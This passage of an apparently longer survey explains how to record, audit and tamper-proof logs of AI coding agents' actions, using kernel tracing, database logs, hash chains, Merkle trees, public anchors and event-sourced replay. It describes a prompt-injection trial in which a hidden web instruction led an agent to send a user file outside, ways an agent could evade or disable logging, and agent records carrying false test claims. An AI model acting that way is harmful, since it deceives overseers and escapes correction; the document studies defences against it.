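Dai and colleagues recorded processes with strace, a long-established tracing tool. Several newer systems for monitoring agents use eBPF, which lets an administrator load small programs into the running Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Each program attaches to a type of event, such as a process opening a file, and runs whenever that event occurs. The kernel checks each program before loading it and rejects it unless it can verify that the program's control flow is bounded and its memory access is valid (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026, *Agent-Warden*).

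The kernel is a good place to record an agent's actions because ordinary programs need to make system calls to it to open files, start other programs and use the network. A harness may log a script as a single command, but a log of system calls can show each file the script opened and each program it started.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF to record an agent's exchanges with its model and its effects on the machine, without changes to the harness. The exchanges are encrypted on the network, so AgentSight reads them inside the encryption library, before the library encrypts a request and after it decrypts a reply. Other eBPF programs record when the agent and its child processes start programs, open files or connect to the network.

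In one trial, a web page contained a hidden instruction that led a coding agent to read a system file listing the machine's users and send it to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and condensed them to 37, which ran from the agent's request for the page to the transfer of the file. A second model analyzed this trace and flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its task.

In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a successor and measured both systems on the same machine. The table shows how much longer Claude Code took to finish three kinds of task with each system running.

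| System | Measured by | Understanding a code repository | Writing code | Compiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | Zheng and colleagues | 3.4% | 4.9% | 0.4% |
| AgentSight | Bao and colleagues | 4.5% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| AgentLoupe | Bao and colleagues | 4.5% | 8.0% | 7.7% |

The first row averages three runs, and the others average five. An agent can take a different number of steps each time it does the same task, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. Still, the slowdown was below 10% in every test, and it would be hard to notice compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model.

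### Linking a system call to the agent's intent

A system call shows which process wrote to which file, but not why. AgentSight uses three clues to link a system call to one of the model's replies. The process should descend from the agent, the call should come within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the reply, and the call's details should match something in the reply, such as a filename or a web address.

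Bao and colleagues describe a case in which these clues fail. An attacker gets an agent to write a script and schedule it to run every hour. An hour later, cron, the system's scheduler, starts the script, which connects to the attacker's computer. Cron does not descend from the agent, and the time window has closed, so AgentSight cannot link the script's actions to the agent.

AgentLoupe handles this case with labels. When the agent sends its model a new prompt, AgentLoupe assigns a label to the process that sent it. The label passes to any program that process starts, any file it writes, and any process that later opens such a file. In the cron example, the script's process picked up the label from the script file, so the researchers could trace the network connection back to the original exchange with the model.

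Labels can also spread too far, because a process that opens a file written by the agent receives the label even if the contents don't affect what the process does next. AgentLoupe limits the spread by starting a new label with each independent prompt. Bao and colleagues demonstrated AgentLoupe in two case studies but have not measured how often it assigns a wrong label or misses a link.

Agent-Warden marks the agent's processes, the files they write, and any process that reads those files. It does not try to recover intent. Cui and colleagues tested it on a script that wrote and renamed a file, which an unrelated program later read. They ran this test 30 times with each of two versions on each of two machines, and Agent-Warden reconstructed the full chain every time. Langfuse, a tool that records events inside an agent's application, did not record the unrelated program's actions because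 nobody had set that program up to report to it.

Agent-Warden slowed a synthetic workload by 0.2% to 3.5%. It misses changes made through memory mapping, which lets a program edit a file as if it were part of the program's memory. It also loses its marks when the machine restarts, so a script that an agent left behind could run after a restart without any mark connecting it to the agent.

For a repair, a complete list of the agent's changes is usually more urgent than the reason for each one. Omitting a change is worse than including an unrelated file, because the omitted change stays unrepaired, while the extra file takes only a little time to check. Intent matters when deciding which changes to keep. The shop wanted the 300 duplicates deleted and the 900 genuine orders left alone, but the system calls for both deletions would look the same.

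### What the database's log adds in the shop example

The kernel on the agent's machine can show that a script connected to the shop's database, but not which orders the script deleted if the database runs on another machine. The database's own log can help identify those orders.

Suppose that the agent ran a clean-up script that was already in the shop's code, and that the script printed "Removed 300 duplicate orders". The harness's log would then contain the command that started the script and that one line of output. A reader would find that it agreed with the agent's report. The database received the actual deletion request, and its log might contain this line:

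`2026-12-01 14:12:07.318 UTC user=shop_agent LOG: statement: DELETE FROM orders WHERE placed_on < CURRENT_DATE AND customer_id IN (SELECT customer_id FROM duplicate_orders)`

The line shows when the deletion began, which the staff need for a restore. It also shows that the script, which was supposed to delete duplicate orders, deleted every earlier order from any customer who had a duplicate. The log does not list the 1,200 orders, but the staff could find them by running a query with the same condition on a copy of the database from just before 14:12. If the script had instead sent order numbers as parameters, the log would normally include them.

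The shop would have this line only if someone had set up logging beforehand. In the PostgreSQL database, statement logging is off by default. An administrator can set it to `mod`, which logs every statement that changes data, or to `all`, which also logs statements that only read data. By default, each line includes the time and a process number but not the user name, which the administrator has to add. The agent also needs its own database credential. If it shares one with the shop's website, its deletions and the customers' 150 new orders will appear under the same name.

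A deletion that appears in the log may have failed, so the staff should check that the orders are gone. In the PostgreSQL mailing-list thread *Doc update proposal for the note on log_statement*, David J. was open to adding a note to the manual that the server logs statements before it executes them. `log_statement` also skips statements with simple syntax errors, which the server can log through a separate setting for errors. According to PostgreSQL, logged statements can reveal sensitive data, including passwords, so the shop has to restrict who can read the log.

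Only a superuser, or a user with a specific privilege, can change the logging setting. pgAudit, an extension that produces more detailed audit logs, also reserves its settings for superusers, because an audit log is pointless if ordinary users can change what it records. An agent with a superuser credential could turn logging off before it deleted anything. It might do so for an innocent reason, such as speeding up a large job.

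The database log would not include the 40 cancellation emails. A kernel log could show a connection to the mail service at 14:20, but the staff would need the mail service's log to see who received a message.

### Who has to be trusted

An outside log is independent only if the agent and its harness can neither avoid it nor write to it. In their main test, Dai and colleagues confined each run to an isolated network whose only exit was the proxy. No connection bypassed the proxy in any of the 84 runs.

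In their earlier setup, both recorders used the same database credential, which would be an easy mistake to repeat. The harness inherited that credential, so a harness could have added entries under the outside recorder's name. None did, and the researchers later gave each recorder a separate credential.

Isolation can also disrupt runs. In one trial, a component of aider could no longer download its model settings and fell back to a much lower limit on reply length. Before the researchers corrected this, seven runs stopped after a single call to the model.

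Kernel logs are reliable only if the kernel is secure. Cui and colleagues assume that the kernel and the program that loads the eBPF code are trustworthy, and that the agent has not gained control of the kernel. Full administrator rights undermine these assumptions because the agent could use them to stop the recording. An agent should therefore not have those rights on a machine that records its actions.

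The operator has to be honest as well, because the owner of the ledger's database can remove the protection that blocks changes to old entries. This matters little to an organisation investigating its own agent, since it would only be deceiving itself, but it matters more when the operator and the injured party are different organisations. In the Replit case, for example, Lemkin depended on logs from the company whose product had deleted his data.

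The model provider's stored copies of model calls can serve as a check on the operator. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls in their main test, and each matched the ledger exactly. For cline and opencode, which stream their requests, the provider returned only 72% of one's calls and 74% of the other's, although every returned copy matched. The copies cover only the traffic with the model, so they cannot confirm what happened to a file or a database.

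The practice of having each party keep its own log comes from earlier research on distributed systems. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007) developed it in *PeerReview* for networks of computers whose owners may not trust one another. Each computer logs the messages it sends and receives. The sender includes with every message a signed statement that commits it to the contents of its log up to that point, and the receiver returns a similar statement. If either computer later removes the message from its log, the other has proof of the change.

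Other computers act as witnesses by fetching the log, feeding the recorded inputs to a correct copy of the software, and comparing the results with the logged outputs. The replay works only for software that always gives the same outputs for the same inputs. Language models often don't, and the outside ledger for agents compares logs without replaying the inputs.

PeerReview can detect a fault only if the fault affects a message that reaches a correctly working computer. It also cannot check whether a computer reports outside information truthfully. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. Exposing the false report would take a second station or a satellite image. The falsified test result in mini-swe-agent was a similar problem, and the exit code served as the second measurement. Haeberlen and colleagues also warn that accountability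 is not enough by itself when a fault can do irrecoverable harm, such as deleting every copy of a file.

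## Append-only logs and what tamper evidence proves

An outside log helps with a recovery only if its entries stay as the recorder wrote them. In the shop example, the staff notice the 14:12 deletion 48 minutes later. In that time, an agent with a powerful enough credential could remove the deletion's log entry or change its timestamp. An append-only log accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. A tamper-evident log may not block a change, but it lets a later check detect one.

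### Permissions and write-once storage

The simplest protection is a database permission. Dai and colleagues gave their recording programs a database role that could insert rows into the log but not update or delete them. They also added a trigger, a small program inside the database that rejects any attempt to update or delete a row. An agent that obtained those programs' credential could add false rows but not alter old ones. A table's owner can remove both protections, so they would not secure the log if a shop kept it in its order database and let the agent work there as the owner.

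Schneier and Kelsey point out in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* that no cryptographic method can prevent someone from deleting log entries. Preventing deletion requires a storage medium that cannot be overwritten, such as a recordable CD, a write-once disk or a paper printout. They mention that Cliff Stoll, who tracked a computer intruder in the 1980s, attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

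Companies also sell write-once logging appliances. Crosby and Wallach note in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that the security of these appliances depends on their operating correctly. An outsider who receives a log from one has to trust the vendor and whoever ran the appliance. Cryptographic methods let the outsider check the log directly.

### A hash chain worked by hand

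These methods use a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 32-byte fingerprint. Changing one character of the input gives a completely different fingerprint, and the methods assume that nobody can find two inputs with the same fingerprint.

In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers the current entry and the fingerprint before it:

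C<sub>i</sub> = H(C<sub>i−1</sub> ‖ X<sub>i</sub>)

Here X<sub>i</sub> is the entry, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins the two pieces of data end to end. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a logging system for agents, traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta, who used it to timestamp documents.

A toy hash function makes the arithmetic easy to follow. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by 10, adds the number in the new entry, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. The chain starts from 0. The last column shows the fingerprints after someone changes entry 2 from 1,200 deletions to 300 and recalculates the chain.

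| Entry | Number | Calculation | Fingerprint | After a full rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Run 12 begins | 12 | 10 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2. Agent deletes 1,200 orders | 1,200 | 10 × 12 + 1,200 = 1,320 | 59 | 32 |
| 3. Agent sends 40 emails | 40 | 10 × 59 + 40 = 630 | 48 | 69 |
| 4. Run 12 ends | 12 | 10 × 48 + 12 = 492 | 7 | 23 |

To check the log, a verifier repeats each calculation and compares the result with the stored fingerprint. Suppose someone changes the 1,200 to 300 and nothing else. The verifier calculates 10 × 12 + 300 = 420, which leaves 32, but the log has 59, so the check on entry 2 fails. If they also replace the 59 with 32, that check passes, but the check on entry 3 fails because 10 × 32 + 40 leaves 69 and the log has 48.

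The intruder can keep recomputing fingerprints to the end of the log. The chain is then 12, 32, 69, 23, and every check passes. Only someone who had kept an original fingerprint from entry 2 or later (59, 48 or 7) would notice the change.

Cutting off the end of the log is even easier. If the intruder removes entries 3 and 4 to hide the emails, the remaining fingerprints, 12 and 59, are still correct. Only someone who had saved a later fingerprint, the 48 or the 7, would notice that entries are missing.

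The toy function is useless for security, because a false entry of 1,103 deletions would also produce 59, since 1,103 is 97 less than 1,200. With SHA-256, finding a false entry that produces the same hash should be infeasible.

A chain also protects only the data that goes into the hash. In Dai and colleagues' table, the hash covered each row's writer, position, type and contents but not its timestamp. The trigger still blocked changes to the timestamp, and Dai and colleagues describe the fix as trivial. But anyone setting up a log for recovery should check that the hash covers timestamps, because the choice of restore point depends on when the damage happened.

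### Signatures and forward integrity

Anyone can calculate an ordinary hash, which is why the intruder could rebuild the chain. A digital signature prevents this as long as the intruder doesn't have the private key. The logging program signs each new hash with that key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. But the private key is usually on the machine that writes the log, so an intruder who takes over that machine can sign a rewritten history.

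Forward integrity limits the damage from such a break-in. A log has this property if an intruder who takes over the logging machine cannot change earlier entries undetected. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined it in a 1997 technical report. *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (Bellare and Yee, 2001) covers random number generators with a similar property and their use in audit logs.

The method that Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, describe is cheap to run. It uses a message authentication code (MAC), a fingerprint that requires a secret key to calculate or check. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere share a starting key, A<sub>0</sub>. For each entry, the logging machine does the following:

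1. It adds the entry to a hash chain and calculates a MAC of the chain's newest fingerprint with the current key, A<sub>j</sub>.
2. It hashes the current key to get the next one: A<sub>j+1</sub> = H(A<sub>j</sub>).
3. It permanently erases A<sub>j</sub>.

Because hashing works in only one direction, an intruder who arrives after entry 3 finds the key for entry 4 but cannot calculate the keys for entries 1 to 3. The intruder can delete those entries but cannot write valid replacements. The trusted machine still has A<sub>0</sub>, so it can calculate every key and check the whole log. When a run finishes properly, the logging machine writes a closing entry and erases its last key, so an intruder who later cuts off the end of the log cannot forge a new closing entry.

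The protection starts only once the machine has erased the old key, so an intruder who arrives between steps 1 and 3 can still alter the newest entry. Entries written after the break-in are unprotected because the intruder then controls what the machine logs.

Schneier and Kelsey designed the method for machines that are often offline, such as electronic wallets. They say a machine with a fast, reliable connection can send each entry to the trusted machine as soon as it writes it. Most agents already need a connection to reach their model, so sending entries immediately is usually the better choice. Forward integrity is more useful as a backup when the connection to the log server fails.

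It also assumes that the logging machine is uncompromised when logging begins. An agent with administrator rights from the start of its run could tamper with the first entry.

### Proving that one entry is in the log

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assume that the logging machine may be dishonest from the start. They rely on outside auditors who collect its signed fingerprints and regularly ask it to prove that it has not changed old entries. These checks are slow with a hash chain, because proving that an old entry leads to the latest fingerprint requires data for every entry in between. For a randomly chosen entry in a log of 80 million, that averages 40 million hashes, or about 800 MB.

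A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The logger hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one fingerprint remains, called the root. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* illustrates the structure with four records. For the shop's four log entries, the calculation is:

- h<sub>1</sub> = H(entry 1), and likewise h<sub>2</sub>, h<sub>3</sub> and h<sub>4</sub>
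- h<sub>12</sub> = H(h<sub>1</sub> ‖ h<sub>2</sub>) and h<sub>34</sub> = H(h<sub>3</sub> ‖ h<sub>4</sub>)
- root = H(h<sub>12</sub> ‖ h<sub>34</sub>)

Suppose an insurer already has the root and wants proof that entry 2, the deletion, is in the log. The shop sends entry 2, h<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>34</sub>. The insurer hashes entry 2 to get h<sub>2</sub>, combines it with h<sub>1</sub> to get h<sub>12</sub>, combines that with h<sub>34</sub>, and compares the result with the root. If the shop had altered entry 2, the result would not match the root. The insurer never sees the other three entries, which might contain customers' details.

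Two hashes were enough for four entries. Doubling the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. A proof for a log of N entries therefore needs about log<sub>2</sub> N hashes: three for eight entries, ten for 1,024, and 27 for 80 million.

### The history tree

A Merkle root covers the log at one moment. A dishonest logger could publish a root at 14:30, rewrite the log entry for the deletion, and publish another root at 15:00. Each root would match the log as it stood when that root was published.

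Crosby and Wallach's history tree is a Merkle tree that lets an auditor compare versions of a log without downloading it. Suppose an auditor has the roots from when the log had three entries and when it had seven. The logger sends five hashes, which cover entries 1–2, entry 3, entry 4, entries 5–6 and entry 7. The auditor calculates the newer root from all five, then calculates the older root by treating everything after entry 3 as empty. If both results match the roots the auditor already has, the first three entries have not changed.

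The researchers' prototype needed about 3 KB of data to prove that any one entry was present in the log of 80 million entries. It recorded 1,750 events per second on one processor core, or 10,500 when other hardware handled the signatures. Adding an entry takes slightly more work than in a hash chain, but checking takes far less.

An organisation that stores signed roots but never compares them doesn't benefit from the tree. Anyone who controls the logger and knows that nobody will audit a particular fingerprint can change the entries behind it undetected. Crosby and Wallach therefore require the programs that submit events to pass each signed fingerprint to auditors straight away, and at least one auditor has to be honest.

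The history tree can also show that a search result is complete. A program can mark an entry as important when submitting it, and the tree carries this mark up to every level above. An auditor who asks for all marked entries can confirm that the logger left none out. If an agent's recorder marked every deletion and every outgoing message, investigators could get a short list of the actions most likely to need repair. The proof covers only entries that reached the log with the right mark.

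Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses the same kind of tree. It now protects billions of certificates, according to *Right to History* (2026), which applies the approach to agents' actions.

Long-lived logs also need a way to remove sensitive data without breaking the chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an access-control system for agents, encrypts the details of each action and can later clear them without removing the row or its hash. The chain can still be verified, but investigators can no longer read what the agent did, so the details have to be kept for longer than damage is likely to go unnoticed.

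### Publishing the latest fingerprint

Someone outside the operator's control has to hold a recent fingerprint, or the operator can rebuild the whole log. Publishing a fingerprint for this purpose is called anchoring. Crosby and Wallach suggest that a timestamping service could print its fingerprints in a newspaper, because nobody can change every copy. Dai and colleagues sent the latest fingerprint of their ledger to a public timestamping service, which returns a signed statement that the fingerprint existed at a certain time.

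Anchoring protects only entries written before the latest anchor. If the shop anchored its log every hour on the hour, someone could rewrite the 14:12 entry without detection until 15:00. More frequent anchoring shortens this window but adds overhead.

To make repairs, the shop also needs a copy of the full log outside the agent's reach, because an anchor doesn't preserve the log's contents. The shop could use the number 7 from the toy chain to prove that its log was changed, but not to work out how many orders the agent deleted.

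### The Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines these methods in a working prototype for agents. The recorder intercepts each tool call and stores an event with eight fields.

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and arguments that the model proposed, without its reasoning |
| Policy evaluation | The safety rules that checked the action, and their verdicts |
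| Human approval | Who approved the action, when, and what they saw |
| Execution | The exact command or request that ran |
| Effects | The returned value, change of state or error |
| Context provenance | The documents and earlier outputs used, and whether the action ran in development or production |
| Code provenance | Fingerprints of the agent's software and tools |
| Delegation provenance | Which other agent requested the action, and with what authority |

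The execution and effects fields matter most for a repair, but they are only as detailed as the tool call. In the shop example, the recorder would store the same command and single line of output as the harness's log. It would not record the 1,200 deletions unless the shop also had it compare the database before and after the command.

The recorder links events in a hash chain and groups them into batches, by default of 100. It builds a Merkle tree for each batch and combines its root, M<sub>t</sub>, with the previous batch's result:

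R<sub>t</sub> = H(M<sub>t</sub> ‖ R<sub>t−1</sub>)

It then publishes R<sub>t</sub> on a public blockchain, a shared log that many independent computers maintain. The events stay private. The recorder can encrypt each event with a separate key, so an operator can let an auditor read three events without revealing the others. If a court compels the operator to hand over the key for a whole batch, every event in it becomes readable.

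In tests with 10,000 events, the full system took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. Ordinary logging took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the overhead was about half of each total. Roughly one event in a hundred completed a batch, which required the recorder to prepare the anchor. Those events took much longer, up to about 30 milliseconds, but that is still short compared with most tool calls.

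Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 directly on the Ethereum blockchain and $2.30 on a layer-2 network, a system built on top of Ethereum. They measured the computation on a test network but assumed the fees and the price of Ethereum's currency, so both costs could change a lot. At one event per second, batches of 100 leave the newest events unprotected for up to 100 seconds. Batches of ten would cut this to ten seconds but raise the layer-2 cost to $22.95.

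The researchers also tampered with the log at ten positions, including the last two entries, and tested which layers detected the tampering. In this test, a fork is a second version of the log that starts the same as the original and then differs.

| Change | Ordinary log | With hash chain | With Merkle trees | With public anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
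| Delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed edits and deletions only at the last entry, where no later fingerprint exposes them. These results apply to a careless intruder who doesn't recalculate the later fingerprints. An intruder who recalculated them all, as in the toy example, would have passed the chain's checks at every position, and would also have passed the Merkle trees' checks if able to replace the stored roots. Protection against a careful intruder comes from the anchor or from a copy stored elsewhere.

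The workloads were mostly synthetic, and the only real agent data came from five SWE-agent runs with 38 events, which the researchers used to check the added delay. They also planted failures in invented logs and searched for them. A text search of the ordinary log for safety checks returned 79 matches, of which one was relevant, while a search by field returned only that one. The researchers wrote the queries themselves and compared the recorder with plain-text logs, so investigators who already have a good logging tool would probably gain less.

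The recorder protects the events it receives, but it cannot detect actions that bypass it. The system is explicitly not designed to guarantee a complete log. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the recorder in secure hardware that can prove to outsiders which software is running. This would make it harder for an operator to disable the recorder unnoticed, but they have not built this setup.

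### Whom the verifier has to trust

Anchors differ mainly in whom a verifier has to trust. The table follows Bindschaedler and colleagues' comparison.

| Anchor | Whom or what the verifier trusts | Who can check it | What the parties agree on beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The operator | The operator | Not applicable |
| Signed digest | The holder of the signing key | Anyone with the public key | Whose key to accept |
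| Timestamping service | The service | Anyone with its certificate | Which service to accept |
| Transparency log | The log's operator | Anyone with a proof | Which log to accept |
| Public blockchain | The chain's continued operation and permanence | Anyone with the event and its proof | No shared intermediary |

A signed digest is a signed list of fingerprints. Amazon's cloud service provides signed digests for CloudTrail, its log of customers' activity. They protect against an intruder in the customer's systems, but in a dispute with Amazon, the customer would be relying on Amazon's own signature.

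A timestamping service is independent of both parties, but it signs any fingerprint it receives. An operator could have two versions of a log timestamped and later show whichever suits it. A transparency log makes this harder if everyone sees the same public list of fingerprints. The table somewhat overstates the trust that such a log requires, since auditors can ask for proof that its past entries have not been changed.

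If a recorder posts two conflicting anchors to a public blockchain, both stay visible. The operator still has to tell verifiers separately which account belongs to the recorder. Verifiers also need the events and proofs, which the blockchain does not store.

Bindschaedler and colleagues conclude that a hash chain with write-once storage is enough for an organisation's internal audits. Parties that have agreed on an auditor may do better with a timestamping service or a transparency log. A public blockchain is worth considering when the parties to a dispute never agreed on anyone to trust, for instance when one company's agent passes a task to another's and the result causes harm. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) also proposes blockchain anchoring for agents, but accepts that the other methods may offer similar properties under different trust assumptions.

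The evidence for preferring a blockchain is thin, because Bindschaedler and colleagues did not test their system against signed digests or timestamps. The fees are small, at $2.30 per 100,000 events, but someone also has to protect the account's key, submit the anchors and watch for delays. A business that only wants to repair its own database has little reason to do this extra work. An agent platform's customer, such as Lemkin, could ask for a contract that names an independent timestamping service and gives the customer a copy of the log.

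### False entries in an intact log

All of these methods protect an entry after someone has written it. Dai and colleagues tested what happens when the entry is false from the start. In 28 runs, they made aider omit a reply or add a false claim about its tests while the harness kept a hash chain over its own record. The chain verified in all 28 runs, but comparing the record with the outside ledger exposed the false record every time. Both results held when the researchers repeated the test with the harness isolated from the network.

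The chain worked as designed. It covered exactly what the harness wrote, and nobody changed the record afterwards. A signature or a blockchain anchor would also have passed verification.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives a short proof that this limit applies generally. Suppose an agent takes a forbidden action and its operator never logs it. The operator's signed entries and the fingerprints that an independent party holds are the same as if the action had never happened, so no check on those entries can distinguish the two cases.

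The same work notes that one authentic entry, together with a complete list of what an agent was allowed to do, can be enough to show that the agent broke a rule, whereas showing that it never did requires independent records that would have captured any violation. For example, if the shop's sealed log contains the command that sent 40 emails, the staff can start writing corrections. Otherwise, they still have to check the mail service's own log before deciding that no customer needs a correction.

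## Event sourcing: computing the state from a log of changes

The logs described so far help investigators find out what an agent changed, but someone still has to restore the data. A log can help with that too if its entries are detailed enough to recompute the data. In event sourcing, a program stores every change as an event and computes the current state from the events.

*Event Sourcing* (Fowler, 2005) described the pattern for business software. The software architect Greg Young says the ideas behind it are not new (Young, in *Transcript of Greg Young's Talk at Code on the Beach 2014*). Fowler's examples include bookkeeping, where the entries in a ledger determine the balance, and version control systems for code.

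The calculation is a fold, which goes through a list in order and updates a running result at each item:

S<sub>n</sub> = f(S<sub>n−1</sub>, e<sub>n</sub>)

Here S<sub>0</sub> is the empty starting state, e<sub>n</sub> is event n, and f is the update function. Applying f to the previous state and event n gives the state after n events. Replaying the same events always gives the same state, as long as f uses only those two inputs.

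### Rebuilding the shop's orders

Suppose the shop's order system works this way and has 5,000 orders at 14:00, after 8,000 events. The update function adds an order when a customer places one, removes an order when someone deletes it, and doesn't change the orders when an email goes out.

| Events | Time | What they contain | Orders afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8,000 | Before 14:00 | Earlier history | 5,000 |
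| 8,001 to 8,030 | 14:00 to 14:12 | 30 orders placed | 5,030 |
| 8,031 to 9,230 | 14:12 | 1,200 orders deleted | 3,830 |
| 9,231 to 9,250 | 14:12 to 14:20 | 20 orders placed | 3,850 |
| 9,251 to 9,290 | 14:20 | 40 cancellation emails sent | 3,850 |
| 9,291 to 9,390 | 14:20 to 15:00 | 100 orders placed | 3,950 |

To rebuild the orders as they stood before the deletion, the staff start with an empty list, apply events 1 to 8,030 and stop. This gives 5,030 orders, including all 1,200 that the agent later deleted. The calculation runs on a separate copy, so the shop can keep taking orders.

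The staff can then repair the live data by appending 900 events that restore the genuine orders. The total becomes 3,950 + 900 = 4,850, which is the original 5,000 plus the 150 new orders minus the 300 duplicates. The log still contains the deletions, followed by the events that correct them. The staff have to work out for themselves which orders were genuine.

This works because each event identifies one order. If the system had instead stored the clean-up script's database command as a single event, a replay the next day could also have removed orders placed earlier on the day of the incident, because the command deleted orders placed before `CURRENT_DATE`. Fowler describes the same problem with exchange rates, where an event from December 5 must be processed with that day's rate even if it is replayed on December 20.

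Events also differ in how easy they are to reverse. In Fowler's example, an event brings a balance to $110. If the event was "add $10", subtracting $10 reverses it, but if it was "set the balance to $110", nobody can tell from the event what the balance was before. A deletion event that contains only an order number also lacks the information needed to reverse it. The system can either store the deleted order's contents in the event or recover them by replaying earlier events.

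### Projections, snapshots and old event formats

Anything computed from the events is a projection, such as the shop's list of current orders or a count of orders per customer. Microsoft's *Event Sourcing Pattern* describes storing these results as materialized views, so the application can read them without replaying the events each time. Developers can write a new projection after an incident and run it over old events. The shop could list every order deleted with the agent's credential, if each event includes the credential.

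A long log takes time to replay, so many systems save a snapshot of the state now and then. With a snapshot from event 8,000, the shop would apply only 30 events instead of 8,030 to compute its state at 14:12. Fowler describes a system that saves a snapshot every night and, after a crash, replays only that day's events. Anyone with the full log can recompute a snapshot, but it cannot replace lost events.

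Stored events stay the same while the software that reads them changes over the years. According to InfoQ's *Versioning of Events in Event Sourced Systems* (2017), Young told a conference that events stored years ago must still be readable today, including by the projections that use them. Apache Pekko's *Schema Evolution for Event Sourced Actors* explains that developers have to handle software changes differently than with an ordinary database, because they normally don't alter or delete events. If the shop starts selling in a second currency, for example, its replay program needs a rule for old orders that have no currency field. Young wrote a book on the subject, *Versioning in an Event Sourced System*.

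The update function also changes. After developers fix a bug in it, replaying the log gives the state the system should have had, which Fowler counts as an advantage. But an investigator may need the state that customers and the agent actually saw. Reproducing that state requires the old version of the code, so the software's version number is worth keeping with the events.

### Why an agent is harder to replay

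Running an agent again rarely reproduces the original run, because the model's output varies. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) warns that even fixing the seed, the number that starts a random generator, does not guarantee that a model service will return the same output. Running an agent again can also repeat the effects of its tools. The shop agent, for example, could send another 40 emails.

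Fowler's solution for ordinary software is to put a gateway in front of every outside system. During a replay, the gateway blocks outgoing changes and answers queries with the responses it saved during the original run. A replay of an agent has to treat the model and every tool as outside systems too, so the replay program reads their outputs from the log instead of calling them.

Restoring an agent to an earlier point and letting it continue is much riskier. Zheng, Yang and colleagues showed in *ACRFence* (2026) that a restored agent can repeat a payment with a new reference number, so the bank treats it as a separate payment.

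A replay system needs a rule for when the agent's code requests a response that is not in the log. *NovaFabric* ends the replay with an error. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) matches calls by name and position, so the third call to a tool receives the third stored response for that tool. It stops if the number of calls changes, but it does not detect a change in their order.

Chronicle replays only the calls that a developer has marked. An unmarked call runs for real, so a replay could delete orders again if nobody had marked the shop's deletion tool. The safe course is to replay on an isolated machine without live credentials.

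The staff need only the fold to rebuild data, and it involves neither the agent nor its model. Replaying the agent's code is useful for other purposes, such as checking whether a fix would have prevented the damage. Chronicle can run one tool with new code and supply everything else from the log. Chawla and Koul tried this on six small incidents they had constructed, including the deletion of a production file. In all six, the tests failed with the faulty tools and passed with the corrected ones. Saving each call added a median of 23 microseconds. The models were simulated, so the results provide little evidence about agents that run with a live model.

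### Four event logs built for agents

*The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the toolkit for OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents. The toolkit saves every event in a conversation as a separate file. An action event contains a tool call the model proposed, and an observation event contains the output of a successful call. Other event types record errors and calls the user rejected. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the toolkit gives the model a summary but keeps the original events.

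To measure the overhead, Wang and colleagues passed 39,870 events from 433 benchmark conversations through the toolkit's file storage. Writing an event took a median of 0.20 milliseconds. Crash recovery, in which the toolkit replays the events and looks for actions that have no result, took a median of 7.4 milliseconds, and 32.1 milliseconds for the longest conversation, which had 358 events. (The paper's text gives a figure under 20 milliseconds, which fits only the replay step.) These delays would be unnoticeable because a model usually takes between 1 and 30 seconds to reply. But the test measured how fast the toolkit reloads a conversation and did not involve restoring files the agent had changed.

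*ESAA* (dos Santos Filho, 2026) proposes a design in which the agent has no permission to write to the project. The agent returns a proposal in a fixed format, such as a patch to a file. An ordinary program called the orchestrator checks the format and the agent's permissions, writes the file, adds events to the log and updates a list of tasks computed from them. A verification command later replays the log and compares a hash of the resulting task list with the stored hash.

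Dos Santos Filho tried ESAA on two projects. A web page with nine tasks produced 49 events, and a clinical dashboard built by four agents had produced 86 events when 31 of its 50 tasks were finished. The hashes matched both times. The hash covers the task list but not the contents of the files, so a match does not show that the files are correct. The orchestrator rejected no proposals in either project, so neither tested how it handles a bad proposal.

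The dashboard's log also left out file writes, on the grounds that a reader could infer them from the entries for claimed and completed tasks. A reader might infer that an agent wrote something, but not what the file contained before or afterwards. The log had only 30 completion events for 31 finished tasks, and the paper does not explain the difference.

*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) presents ActiveGraph, which stores an agent's goals, rules, model replies and tool results as events. It files each model reply under a hash of the whole request, and each tool result under the tool's name and a hash of its arguments. During a replay, ActiveGraph returns the stored response to a request with the same hash.

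ActiveGraph has two replay modes. Strict mode reruns the agent's code, compares each new event with the stored one and stops at the first difference. Permissive mode rebuilds the state from the log and makes a new call wherever someone has edited a prompt.

ActiveGraph can also fork a run by copying its events up to a chosen point and continuing from there. A fork at step 150 of a 200-step run makes no new calls for the steps it shares with the original. An investigator could fork the shop agent's run just before 14:12 to find out whether a clearer instruction would have prevented the deletion. The tools are live again after that point, so the investigator would have to connect them to a copy of the database.

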